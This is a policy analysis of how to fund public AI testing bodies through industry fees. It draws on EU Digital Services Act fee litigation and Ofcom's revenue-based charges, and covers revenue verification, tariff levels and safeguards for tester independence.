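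The Commission has the better argument on group profit. A multinational can partly choose how much profit to leave in its Irish subsidiary, and an AI laboratory inside a rich group may lose money every year by design. If a regulator does use a profit cap, it should base the cap on the group's profit.

The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (10 September 2025) did not decide that question. It annulled TikTok's fee because of how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users. The companies had reported their user numbers using different methods, and some would not share details. The Commission had therefore estimated every company's users from the data of two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each fee decision.

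The judges accepted that the Commission could use one method for every company. They noted that the fee depends on how a service's user numbers compare with those of other services. Likewise, if every company overstated its AI revenue by 10%, no company's share would change.

But the judges held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission had to put it in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts on this type of EU regulation, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The court reached the same result in Meta's case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The court did not rule on the cap or on charging one company for another's shortfall.

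Neither company got its money back. The judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they worried that refunds would leave the Commission unable to do its supervisory work. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, while the Commission corrected the procedure.

The Commission instead appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*) and also appealed in TikTok's (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026). The 12 months cannot start while the appeals continue.

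The Commission kept charging fees in the meantime. It issued a new fee decision for Stripchat, a pornography site, on 26 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act*. All the companies paid their 2025 fees on time, but six of them went to court. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven cases still pending at the end of March 2026, including the two appeals.

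Amazon, which expected to pay nothing in the first year, and Google are now among the companies suing. Google did not challenge its 2023 fee but has challenged both of its fees since then. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the new cases again challenge the use of group profit and the user figures, so the courts may still have to decide whether the cap is lawful.

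The Commission could also change the system itself. On 4 December 2026 it asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA is working (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

An AI regulator could avoid the procedural mistake fairly easily. If New York's Department of Financial Services bases its AI assessment on revenue, for example, it should define AI revenue in a regulation and invite comments before it sends any invoices. It should still expect lawsuits. TikTok has challenged its fee three years in a row, although the first was only about €3.9 million.

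### Old revenue in a fast-growing market

Revenue can also give the wrong shares of the costs because it is out of date. Ofcom used revenue from 2024 to divide its costs for the year that began in April 2026. The delay hardly matters if companies grow at similar rates, since their shares stay about the same, but AI developers have grown at different rates.

Suppose firm A's revenue grows from $2 billion to $24 billion in two years, while rival firm B's grows from $10 billion to $20 billion. The two firms have to cover $10 million between them.

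| | Share on old revenue | Fee | Share on current revenue | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 17% | $1.67 million | 55% | $5.45 million |
| Firm B | 83% | $8.33 million | 45% | $4.55 million |

On the old figures, B pays five times as much as A even though A is now the larger company. B overpays by about $3.8 million.

Real companies have diverged even more. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, almost ten times Anthropic's. If the two companies had split a bill in proportion to their revenue that year, Anthropic would have paid about 9% of it, compared with 63% if the split were based on revenue from the third quarter of 2026.

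A doesn't necessarily make up the difference later. Two years on, it will pay a share based on its $24 billion, but that payment covers a later year's costs. A gives back what it saved only if its market share falls again, when it will overpay for two years. Overpaying would be hardest on a company in trouble. If B's revenue fell from $20 billion to $1 billion, its bills would still be based on the $20 billion.

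Auditors have already checked old figures, and a regulator can use them to set the tariff before the year begins. The EU combines old and newer data. For the fees it charged in late 2025, it divided the cost using the user figures available that August, but based the cap on the previous year's profits. An AI regulator could similarly use newer revenue figures if it was willing to correct some bills.

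### A minimum fee

The simplest way to charge a laboratory with no revenue is to set a minimum fee for every company that has trained a frontier model. The regulator could base the minimum on the work it has to do for any developer, such as reading its filings and keeping staff on call for incidents. If this work took 1,000 hours a year per developer at $250 an hour, the minimum would be $250,000.

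The minimum could apply in two ways. Under a floor, each company pays $250,000 or its revenue-based share, whichever is higher. Under an entry charge, every company pays $250,000 and the regulator splits the remaining cost among them in proportion to revenue. The table shows both for a $10 million budget.

| | No minimum | Floor | Entry charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $30 billion | $7.5 million | $7.31 million | $7.19 million |
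| Developer with $10 billion | $2.5 million | $2.44 million | $2.56 million |
| Laboratory with no revenue | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The entry charge follows the regulator's costs more closely, but it raises the middle developer's bill and cuts the largest developer's bill the most. A floor is better if the only aim is to make the laboratory pay something.

A minimum fee costs little to administer because nobody has to measure anything. The burden falls on companies and non-profit groups that train large models without selling them. They should be able to afford it for now, since $250,000 is less than 0.2% of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost. If that cost fell to $14 million, the minimum would be nearly 2% of it, and the regulator would need to consider exempting universities and charities.

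Because the company owes the minimum for training the model, it would pay the same whether it kept the model secret, sold it or gave it away. The fee therefore wouldn't discourage free releases.

A minimum fee would be harder to collect from abroad. A foreign developer that puts its model online, with no office or customers in the country, could ignore the invoice. Threatening to block its sales would have no effect, and people could still download copies of the model from elsewhere. The fee would also raise very little. It would cover routine work on a secretive laboratory, but an expensive examination of one of its models would have to be billed separately.

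### Counting spending as well as revenue

Spending on AI is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory is building. The FRONTIER Act bill applies its stricter duties only to developers that meet both a spending test and a revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion over three years and sold nothing would therefore not be subject to those duties. It would be if meeting either test were enough.

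The bill covers only developers that have trained a frontier model, so that change would not affect a retailer that spent $2 billion on AI software for its warehouses. It would mainly burden laboratories with large budgets and few sales. The yearly audit and other duties would cost them far more than a $250,000 minimum fee, but a company that can spend $1 billion on developing AI can afford an audit.

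A regulator could go further and use spending to calculate the fee. Suppose the developer with $30 billion of revenue spends $20 billion on AI, the one with $10 billion spends $15 billion, and the laboratory spends $1 billion. If the regulator allocates half of its $10 million in proportion to revenue and half in proportion to spending, the three pay $6.53 million, $3.33 million and $140,000 respectively. The second developer pays about $830,000 more than it would if the fee were based on revenue alone, while the laboratory still pays less than it would under the minimum fee.

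Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. A threshold requires only a rough figure from most companies, but a fee requires a precise one from every company. Companies would have to separate research staff from other engineers, and computers that train models from computers that serve customers. A developer that rents its computers could use its invoices, but one that owns them would have to estimate their annual cost.

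The bill's definition would also need to change before being used for this purpose, because it counts spending on security and evaluation. If the laboratory in the example above spent another $100 million testing its models, it would owe about $13,500 more. The amount is trivial, but a safety regulator shouldn't charge companies for doing safety work. Spending is therefore more useful for deciding which firms are covered than for calculating what they owe.

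### Provisional bills

A regulator can mostly fix the problem of basing fees on old revenue by sending a provisional bill and correcting it when the year's accounts are ready. In the earlier example, A would pay $1.67 million at first and another $3.79 million later, and B would get $3.79 million back. New York already bills virtual currency firms provisionally and then adjusts the bills to match its actual costs.

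This requires the regulator to do a second calculation and send a second set of invoices. B also goes without the money it overpaid until the correction. At 5% interest, that costs B about $190,000 a year, which the regulator could add to A's final bill. The correction is an unexpected extra charge for A, but it is less than 0.02% of A's revenue.

A more serious risk is that a company fails before it pays the correction. The regulator would then have to get the money for B's refund elsewhere, probably from the other payers. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting companies estimate their current revenue for the first bill and charging them interest if the estimate is too low.

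Developers should also get only one correction for each year. They are dividing a fixed sum, so if one company restates its accounts three years later, everyone's share changes slightly. The regulator should make each year's shares final on a fixed date and recover any shortfall found later only from the company that made the error.

The EU instead adjusts for the Commission's costs without recalculating each company's share, an approach that would suit AI badly. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows that the Commission spent €45.8 million in 2024, about €0.5 million more than it had estimated. Companies paid €58.2 million for 2025, but the Commission hired staff later than planned and spent only €42.6 million. It is subtracting the €15.7 million surplus from its estimate for 2027.

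The credit goes to the companies that pay the fee for 2027, in proportion to the users they have by then. Stripchat lost its designation in 2025, so it gets no credit for anything it overpaid in 2024, while a newly designated company gets part of the credit without having paid in. Where companies' shares change as fast as they do in AI, the regulator should return any surplus to the companies that paid it.

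### Quarterly returns

Quarterly returns would keep the shares more current, and the FCC already resets its telephone contribution every quarter. Suppose A's revenue in the four quarters is $3 billion, $5 billion, $7 billion and $9 billion, while B earns $5 billion in each. If the regulator recovers $2.5 million a quarter, A's share rises from 38% in the first quarter to 64% in the last. A pays $5.25 million over the year, but would pay $5.45 million if the regulator billed once using the full year's revenue.

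A difference of $200,000 is small compared with the cost of the extra returns. If each return costs $30,000 to prepare, three more a year would cost ten companies $900,000 in total, all to divide a budget of $10 million. Smaller developers would pay the most relative to their revenue, because a return for $600 million costs nearly as much to prepare as one for $20 billion. Listed companies in the United States already publish quarterly results, so private companies would have more extra work to do.

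An AI regulator could get most of the benefit by asking each company for a single return, showing its revenue in the latest four quarters, just before sending the provisional bills. It would then correct the bills once, after receiving the audited accounts.

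## Checking the revenue figures a company reports

Auditors check a company's total revenue but don't usually check how much of it comes from AI. They also tend to disregard small errors, often those below about 0.5% of revenue. For a company with $400 billion of revenue, that threshold is $2 billion. If the company earns $20 billion from AI, a $2 billion error is a tenth of its fee base.

A regulator needs separate evidence for the AI revenue figure. Ofcom's rules are a good starting point because more than 40 companies have tried to follow them.

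### What Ofcom asks companies to send

Ofcom generally expects a company notifying it for the first time to provide:

- details of every regulated service, including any with no revenue
- a spreadsheet showing how it calculated its QWR, with a commentary explaining the main assumptions
- the sources of its revenue data, with extracts where possible
- a reconciliation between QWR and the revenue in its financial statements
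- the method it used to split any revenue, and why it preferred that method to the others it considered
- the exchange rates it used and where they came from
- a senior manager's declaration

Listing services that earn nothing is useful because a reviewer can challenge a suspiciously low figure much more easily than they can notice a missing service.

The reconciliation must explain the main differences between QWR and the revenue in the accounts, unless the company can show that this isn't practicable. Companies must also follow normal accounting standards, so they may not deduct expenses they usually report as costs. The same rule would matter a great deal for AI developers, because deducting computing and infrastructure costs would have nearly halved Anthropic's fee base in the second quarter of 2026.

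The choice of exchange rate can determine whether a company owes a fee. Suppose a company has $318 million of QWR, and the pound averages $1.28 over the year but ends it at $1.25. Its QWR is £248 million at the average rate, just under the £250 million threshold, but £254 million at the closing rate. Ofcom normally expects companies to use the average rate, so this company would owe nothing.

Some of these items are legal requirements and others are only guidance. Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the draft regulations, lists supporting calculations, annual financial statements, apportionment details and exchange rates among the evidence companies would have to supply. The spreadsheet and commentary come from Ofcom's guidance. A company can depart from the guidance, but Ofcom expects it to explain why.

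In Ofcom's *Annex 11 draft manner of notification document*, the senior manager vouches for the evidence "to the best of my knowledge and belief". This declaration gives a named person a reason to ask questions before signing, but it is much weaker than an audit because nobody outside the company has checked the evidence.

### What went wrong in the first year

Ofcom sent some companies statutory information requests about their first notifications, then published reminders about the most common problems. Some companies had left out information that the guidance recommended, or had not explained why they took a different approach.

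Many of the reminders concern how companies divided their revenue between the relevant parts of their services and everything else. Ofcom told companies to justify their apportionment methods and to justify leaving out any large source of revenue.

Companies that sent both a spreadsheet and a commentary had fewer questions to answer, especially if they ran several services with several sources of revenue. An AI regulator should make both compulsory from the start. The extra work is small for a company that has already done the calculation.

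The reminders are evidence of poor explanations, but not of cheating. Ofcom did not report how many companies received information requests or whether any had to correct their QWR. The timing may also have contributed to the problems, because Ofcom published the final guidance on 21 November 2025, less than three weeks before the notification window opened (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2025).

Ofcom also uses information requests to collect later years' figures, so companies are legally required to provide those as well. It has warned that it may take enforcement action against companies that fail to meet their obligations.

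### An evidence file for an AI developer

An AI developer could use the same structure, starting with a list of every product that runs one of its models, including free products and those it sells through partners. The regulator could compare the list with the developer's website, app stores and the models that cloud companies offer.

The developer would then need records to support each product's revenue figure. The table shows which of these records an auditor has normally checked.

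| Record | Who holds it | Already audited? |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue for the year | Developer | Yes |
| Revenue by sales route | Developer | Only if the notes to the accounts show it |
| Tokens by model and product | Developer, or whoever runs the model | No |
| Dated price lists and discounts | Developer | List prices are public; auditors may sample discounts |
| Amounts a cloud company collected for the developer | Both | Auditors usually test the totals |
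| Customer bills when the cloud company is the seller | Cloud company | Only as part of its own total |
| Share of tokens a partner resells | Partner | No |
| Charges between companies in one group | Group | They cancel out in the group's accounts |

A reconciliation would connect these records to the audited total. For a software group with $20 billion of revenue, it might look like this:

| | Amount | Evidence |
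|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the audited accounts | $20 billion | Annual accounts |
| Less products without AI | $9 billion | Sales by product |
| Less the non-AI share of bundles | $3.5 billion | $5 billion of sales, with a fixed AI share of 30% |
| Less sales that resellers will pay the fee on | $0.5 billion | Resale certificates |
| AI revenue | $7 billion | |

At a tariff of 0.025%, the group would owe $1.75 million. Every dollar in the accounts is either in the fee base or in a named deduction, so the reviewer can concentrate on the largest deductions. If 5% of the $9 billion came from products with AI features that the group had overlooked, up to $450 million would be missing from the base.

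The regulator can also check token sales by multiplying the tokens in the usage logs by their prices. Suppose a developer's business customers sent 300 trillion tokens to a model in a year and received 60 trillion. At $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, these would cost $1.8 billion at list price, or $1.62 billion after an average discount of 10%. If the developer reported only $1.2 billion, it would have to explain the other $420 million. It might have given larger discounts or free trials, or left some sales out.

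For this test the regulator needs only monthly token totals for each model and product, not what customers wrote. It could ask the developer's auditor to compare a sample of the totals with the underlying logs and bills.

A developer can't supply all the records. Anthropic should receive statements of what Amazon billed on its behalf when it sells Claude through Amazon's cloud, but when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own account, only Microsoft has the customers' bills. If a law charged OpenAI for those sales without giving the regulator power to question Microsoft, the regulator couldn't check a large part of OpenAI's return.

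### Transfers inside a group

The parts of a large company also charge each other for services. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the annual revenue of its chip business at over $20 billion, which Amazon earned by renting out computers that contained the chips. He estimated that if the chip business were a separate company and sold the same year's output to Amazon's cloud business and other buyers, its revenue would be about $50 billion. Much of the difference would presumably be payments from one part of Amazon to another.

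A regulator should count only what customers outside a company's corporate group pay. Otherwise the group could change its fee by changing an internal price. Suppose an AI laboratory licenses a model to its sister company for $100 million, when an outside buyer would pay $400 million. If a 0.025% fee applied to the laboratory alone, the low price would reduce the fee by $75,000. If the law covered the whole group, the regulator would start from the sister company's sales to outside customers, and the internal price would not affect the fee.

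### Warning signs

A company may have a good reason to change how it splits revenue, such as better usage logs, but a change that lowers the fee deserves a closer look. Suppose a software bundle earned $2 billion last year, and the company counted 30% of that as AI revenue because subscribers used its AI assistant on 30% of their documents. This year the bundle earned $3 billion, and the company switched to the share of time subscribers spent using the assistant, which was 12%. Its reported AI revenue fell from $600 million to $360 million, even though the bundle's total revenue grew by half.

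The regulator should ask for this year's figure under both methods. If subscribers used the assistant on 35% of their documents this year, the old method would give $1.05 billion, and the change would have cut the fee from about $263,000 to $90,000. The company could still argue for measuring time, but it would have to show both figures when it did.

The regulator can also check whether changes of method across companies mostly lower fees. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower fees, at least nine out of ten changes would lower them only about 1% of the time. Such a result would suggest that companies look for better methods mainly when they expect to save money, though it wouldn't prove that any one company had cheated.

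Another warning sign is a return that disagrees with the revenue a company reports to investors for each segment, or division. But segments can be much broader than AI, and companies redraw them. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the quarter to September 2026, divide the company into "Agents and Infra", with revenue of $76.8 billion, and "Devices and Consumer", with $15.5 billion. Microsoft had previously reported Azure in its Intelligent Cloud segment. A reviewer comparing returns from before and after the change would need the older figures in the new format.

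Companies sometimes publish more detailed figures for other reasons. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft had just given Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. That figure still combines AI with storage, databases and other cloud services, so a checker can use it only to rule out a return that reports more AI revenue from Azure than Azure's total revenue.

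### AI revenue announced to shareholders

The simplest warning sign is AI revenue that a company announces to shareholders but leaves out of its return. Companies want their AI business to look large to investors, but a fee gives them a reason to underreport it. A gap between the two figures may still be innocent, because companies define AI revenue so loosely in their announcements.

UC Today's *Microsoft Earnings* reported in 2026 that Microsoft's AI business had reached an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, Microsoft has given a total for this business only twice and did not update the figure when it reported results for the year to June. A company filing showed that $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue that year came from OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft and pays it a share of its revenue.

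Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft's AI business had about $34 billion in revenue over the year, which would make OpenAI's share roughly 70%. If that total includes all of OpenAI's payments, only about $10 billion came from other customers. An AI fee that already covered OpenAI's sales should exclude those payments so that the same money isn't charged twice. Microsoft could then properly report $10 billion or less, despite having publicized a figure of $37 billion, and its fee at 0.025% would be at most $2.5 million instead of $9.25 million.

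Amazon's figure is harder to interpret. In his letter, Jassy put the AI run rate of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at "over $15 billion" in the first quarter of 2026. He described services for building models, running them and creating agents, as well as Amazon's own chips, and noted that AI customers buy many other cloud services. He didn't specify which of these sales the $15 billion includes.

Later announcements were no clearer. Amazon (2026) gave a run rate of $184 billion for AWS as a whole in the third quarter, but only growth rates for Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors, reported that spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies had grown almost sevenfold in a year, while the number of tokens had grown almost seventeenfold. The two rates may cover different customers, so they don't show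 how much the price of a token fell.

A dollar figure for Bedrock would be more useful to a regulator than the AI run rate, because most of Bedrock's revenue comes from people using models. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports Jassy's prediction that Bedrock could become as big as EC2, Amazon's main service for renting out computers. If he is right, the Bedrock figure will matter more.

For Alphabet, the nearest equivalent is probably Google Cloud's revenue. Moyo (2026), in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*, put it at $24.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 82% in a year. This figure includes ordinary storage and office software and leaves out advertising beside the AI summaries in Google's search results, so it does not measure Alphabet's AI revenue.

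None of these figures could serve as a fee base, but they are useful because each company had to decide what to include before announcing them. A company that has calculated its AI revenue for shareholders can hardly claim that it cannot do so for a regulator. The regulator should ask for that calculation and a reconciliation with the company's return. Microsoft's reconciliation might start with the $37 billion run rate, convert it into revenue for the year, and then subtract OpenAI's payments and other computing rent.

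### Keeping the figures confidential

An evidence file would contain valuable secrets, such as the discounts a developer gives large customers and how heavily they use each model. A regulator can protect these without treating the entire file as confidential. Ofcom warned in its draft guidance on gathering information that blanket claims of confidentiality are "unhelpful and unlikely to be accepted", as quoted in Meta's response to the draft. A company should mark the particular figures whose disclosure would harm it and explain why.

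Accounting methods are usually less sensitive than revenue figures, and some British telecoms companies already publish theirs. BT's *Accounting methodology document 2020* has chapters on direct allocations and apportionment models. KCOM's *Description of cost accounting system 2022 23* does the same for a smaller company in Hull, and its accounting model separates out income from outside the regulated business. If AI developers published similar documents, their competitors could object to an unreasonable method without seeing anyone's sales figures. Competitors would have good reason to read the documents, because one company's underreporting raises everyone else's fee.

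Publishing a company's fee can reveal its confidential revenue. If the tariff is 0.025% and the regulator announces that a company paid $1.75 million, anyone can work out that it had $7 billion of AI revenue. Ofcom published the list of its first payers in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who paid more.

Withholding individual fees does not keep revenue confidential when only two companies pay. Suppose a regulator has to recover $10 million from two developers and charges one of them $7.4 million on $20 billion of AI revenue. That developer can calculate that their combined AI revenue is about $27 billion and its rival's is about $7 billion. Charging by revenue band would hide the exact figure but make the fees less accurate. With ten payers, the problem largely disappears because each company could work out only the combined revenue of the other nine.

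### When a rougher figure is better

A full audit of every return would cost too much for a small fee. For the software group with $7 billion of AI revenue, even a 10% error would change the fee by only about $175,000. If an audit of the AI figure costs $600,000, auditing ten companies would cost $6 million, more than half of a $10 million regulatory budget. If an accountant could instead test the reconciliation and a sample of bills for $100,000 per company, the total would be $1 million.

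The regulator should use the limited tests on companies with warning signs and on a few others chosen at random. It would need stronger powers for rare, serious disputes. Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* covers reports by an outside expert, interviews and audits, as well as information notices. An AI law should state that the regulator can use such powers to check fee returns.

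Some figures are so hard to check that a rougher one would be more accurate in practice. Suppose an AI assistant accounts for 35% of the revenue from a $5 billion software bundle, or $1.75 billion. The company reports only $750 million, based on a customer survey that puts the share at 15%, and the regulator can't repeat the survey. The reported figure is $1 billion too low. A fixed share of 30% would give $1.5 billion, which is only $250 million too low, and the regulator could check it from the bundle's sales alone.

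If the company ran the survey honestly and found 33%, the survey would be better than the fixed share. A regulator could therefore accept a company's own figure when an independent accountant can reproduce it from the company's records, and use the fixed share otherwise. The regulator doesn't need rough shares for models sold by the token, because it can check the bills against the usage logs.

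## Setting the rate and seeing who pays

Once a regulator has reliable revenue figures, it can calculate the tariff. For a public body that tests frontier models, the tariff would probably be around 0.1% or less, and two companies would pay most of the money.

### What a testing body costs

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test the most capable models.

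AISI is much larger. DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If AISI spread that evenly over the three years from April 2027, its total budget would be £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million and £100 million is about $134 million.

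Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has a separate bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. He called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 figure. The stopgap funding law expires on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

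These budgets pay for more than testing developers' models before release. AISI funds research, and CAISI plans to analyse Chinese models. A fee law would have to specify which of this work developers pay for, because an American developer could fairly object to funding tests of a Chinese rival that pays nothing. The choice can change the fee a lot. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives a figure of $55 million for all the AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Recovering that whole amount would cost developers five and a half times as much as recovering CAISI's $10 million.

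### The tariff

A reasonable estimate of the payers' AI revenue is $100 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. The third-quarter figures 凤凰网科技 reported for the two companies together annualise to $108 billion.

Half the estimate is $50 billion, a little less than the two companies earned in the first nine months of 2026. Double the estimate is $200 billion, roughly the size of the whole generative AI market according to an outside estimate that You and Bye cite.

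| Annual budget | $50 billion of revenue | $100 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026: $10 million | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| CAISI, 2027 request: $28 million | 0.056% | 0.028% | 0.014% |
| AISI, as planned: $80 million | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| CAISI, withdrawn amendment: $100 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| AISI, with the new money: $134 million | 0.268% | 0.134% | 0.067% |

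AISI's planned budget would require a tariff of 0.08% of the payers' revenue, or about seven hours of their sales each year. That is still about three times the 0.025% rate used for Ofcom's fee. Ofcom's online safety work costs more, but its rate is lower because it divides the costs among companies with several times as much revenue.

The tariff would also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. To raise $20 million a quarter from these two companies, a regulator would have needed a tariff of 0.19% in the first quarter but 0.074% in the third.

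If a legislature had fixed the rate at 0.19% in the spring, the fee would have raised about $51 million in the third quarter, more than two and a half times what the body needed. The law should therefore specify which costs the fee recovers and let the regulator calculate the rate.

Using older revenue would make the tariff look much higher. In the third quarter of 2025 the two companies were earning about $21 billion a year between them. The same $80 million budget would be 0.38% of that, nearly five times the tariff on $100 billion. Comparisons of AI fees between countries should therefore include the amounts companies pay as well as the percentages.

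### Two companies would pay most of it

Thirty-four leading AI start-ups earn close to $80 billion a year in total, and Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of it, according to an analysis by The Information reported in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Even successful companies like Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition, which have each passed $500 million in revenue, would pay very little.

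The list leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. If the fee covered the whole generative AI market of $175 billion to $200 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would still pay between 53% and 60% of the total fee. The exact share would depend on how the law treated bundles, advertising and resale.

If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only payers, Anthropic would pay about $50 million of AISI's planned $80 million and OpenAI $30 million, based on third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's share rose from 45% to 63% between the first and second quarters, so which company pays more can change within months.

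A regulator could make the payments more even by splitting part of its budget equally. Suppose five companies have to cover a budget of 100:

| Share of revenue | Revenue fee only | A fifth of the budget split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 44 |
| 25% | 25 | 24 |
| 15% | 15 | 16 |
| 9% | 9 | 11.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.8 |

In the last column, each company pays 4 plus a share of the remaining 80 in proportion to its revenue. The smallest company's bill rises almost fivefold, yet the two largest still pay 68 of the 100, down from 75. To bring the largest payment down to 30, the regulator would have to split two-thirds of the budget equally, and the company with 1% of the revenue would pay 13.7. Splitting part of the budget equally makes sense where each developer creates some fixed work for the regulator, but it is a poor way to reduce dependence on the largest payers.

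### Whether a large payer could influence the tester

If a company that pays half of a tester's budget stopped paying, the other four companies in the example would have to pay twice as much, or the tester would have to cut its work by half. A reserve of 25 would cover the shortfall for six months while the regulator went to court or reset the tariff. The government could also lend the money, as it did for Ofcom's early work.

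A large payer could also lobby for a smaller budget. At a 63% share, Anthropic would save 63 cents of every dollar the legislature cut, while a company with a 1% share would save one cent. But developers have strong reasons to want lenient tests even when taxpayers fund them. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so a test result that delayed an important model could cost it far more than its $50 million share of the fee.

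The fee therefore threatens independence less than it first appears to, provided the law makes it compulsory. A company that dislikes a result can decline to renew a gift, but it can't cancel a legal debt.

Britain already accepts such gifts. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and under control, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million.

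Neither gift pays for AISI to test models before release. But the credits give the new lab a reason to build its work around two companies' products, and it would need other funding if the companies stopped providing them. A compulsory fee would be a safer source of funding for a tester than such gifts.

### Pooled industry money or none

The case for industry funding starts with the small organisations that now test models for developers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press), Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that these organisations are vulnerable because they depend on the companies whose models they test. They compare this dependence with that of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

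Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the testers, so that a developer could no longer reward a lenient tester with another contract. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for testers, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference.

One proposal would have each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Capital spending is an awkward base for the contribution because a developer that rents its computers may have little, while the cloud company that owns them has a lot. A revenue-based fee would charge the developer more reliably. Writing the fee into law would also stop a company from leaving the fund after a bad test result.

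Even when developers pool their money, they may all prefer an easy standard, so the fund could end up with tests that they can all pass.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy address this problem in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They were responding to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models to the new body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

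Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The article compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

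They are right about standards, and following their advice would cost little. If a tenth of AISI's $80 million went on writing standards, taxpayers would pay $8 million and the tariff that funds the rest would fall from 0.08% to 0.072%. Funding the tests through a compulsory fee that the regulator collects and spends avoids the main fault of the credit-rating system, because the developer doesn't choose who tests its model.

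Government funding can also create a conflict of interest. Gates and Szakal's presentation lists worldwide adoption of American AI and market dominance over foreign competitors among the aims of CAISI's larger budget. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a finding that one of their models is unsafe. Funding standards from general taxation would keep developers' money out of the process, but the tester would still need legal protection against interference by ministers.

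Different safeguards deal with different worries:

| Worry | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A company stops paying after a bad result | A legal duty to pay, with a reserve |
| A tester wants repeat business | The fund or regulator assigns testers and rotates them |
| Companies together press for easy standards | Taxpayers fund the standards; public members outnumber industry on the board |
| A company pays but won't show its model | The same law or agreement requires both payment and access |
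| Testers hope to work for the company later | Stable careers in testing and rules on changing jobs |
| A company interferes with a test | A protected reporting channel and penalties for retaliation |
| Ministers want a favourable result | Fixed-term appointments and a duty to publish findings |

A fee law could overlook testers' access to models more easily than any other safeguard. Developers now decide which models outsiders may examine, usually one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want any agreement to tie long-term funding to access, including access to models used only inside the company. A tester with $80 million but no access to those internal models could miss the most important risks.

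### When many countries charge

If ten countries each charge 0.025% of worldwide revenue, a developer pays 0.25% in total. On revenue of $10 billion, that is $25 million, compared with $2.5 million if only one country charges the fee. A company with a 5% profit margin would pay a twentieth of its profit. Ten bodies the size of AISI would cost 0.8% of revenue, or $80 million on revenue of $10 billion.

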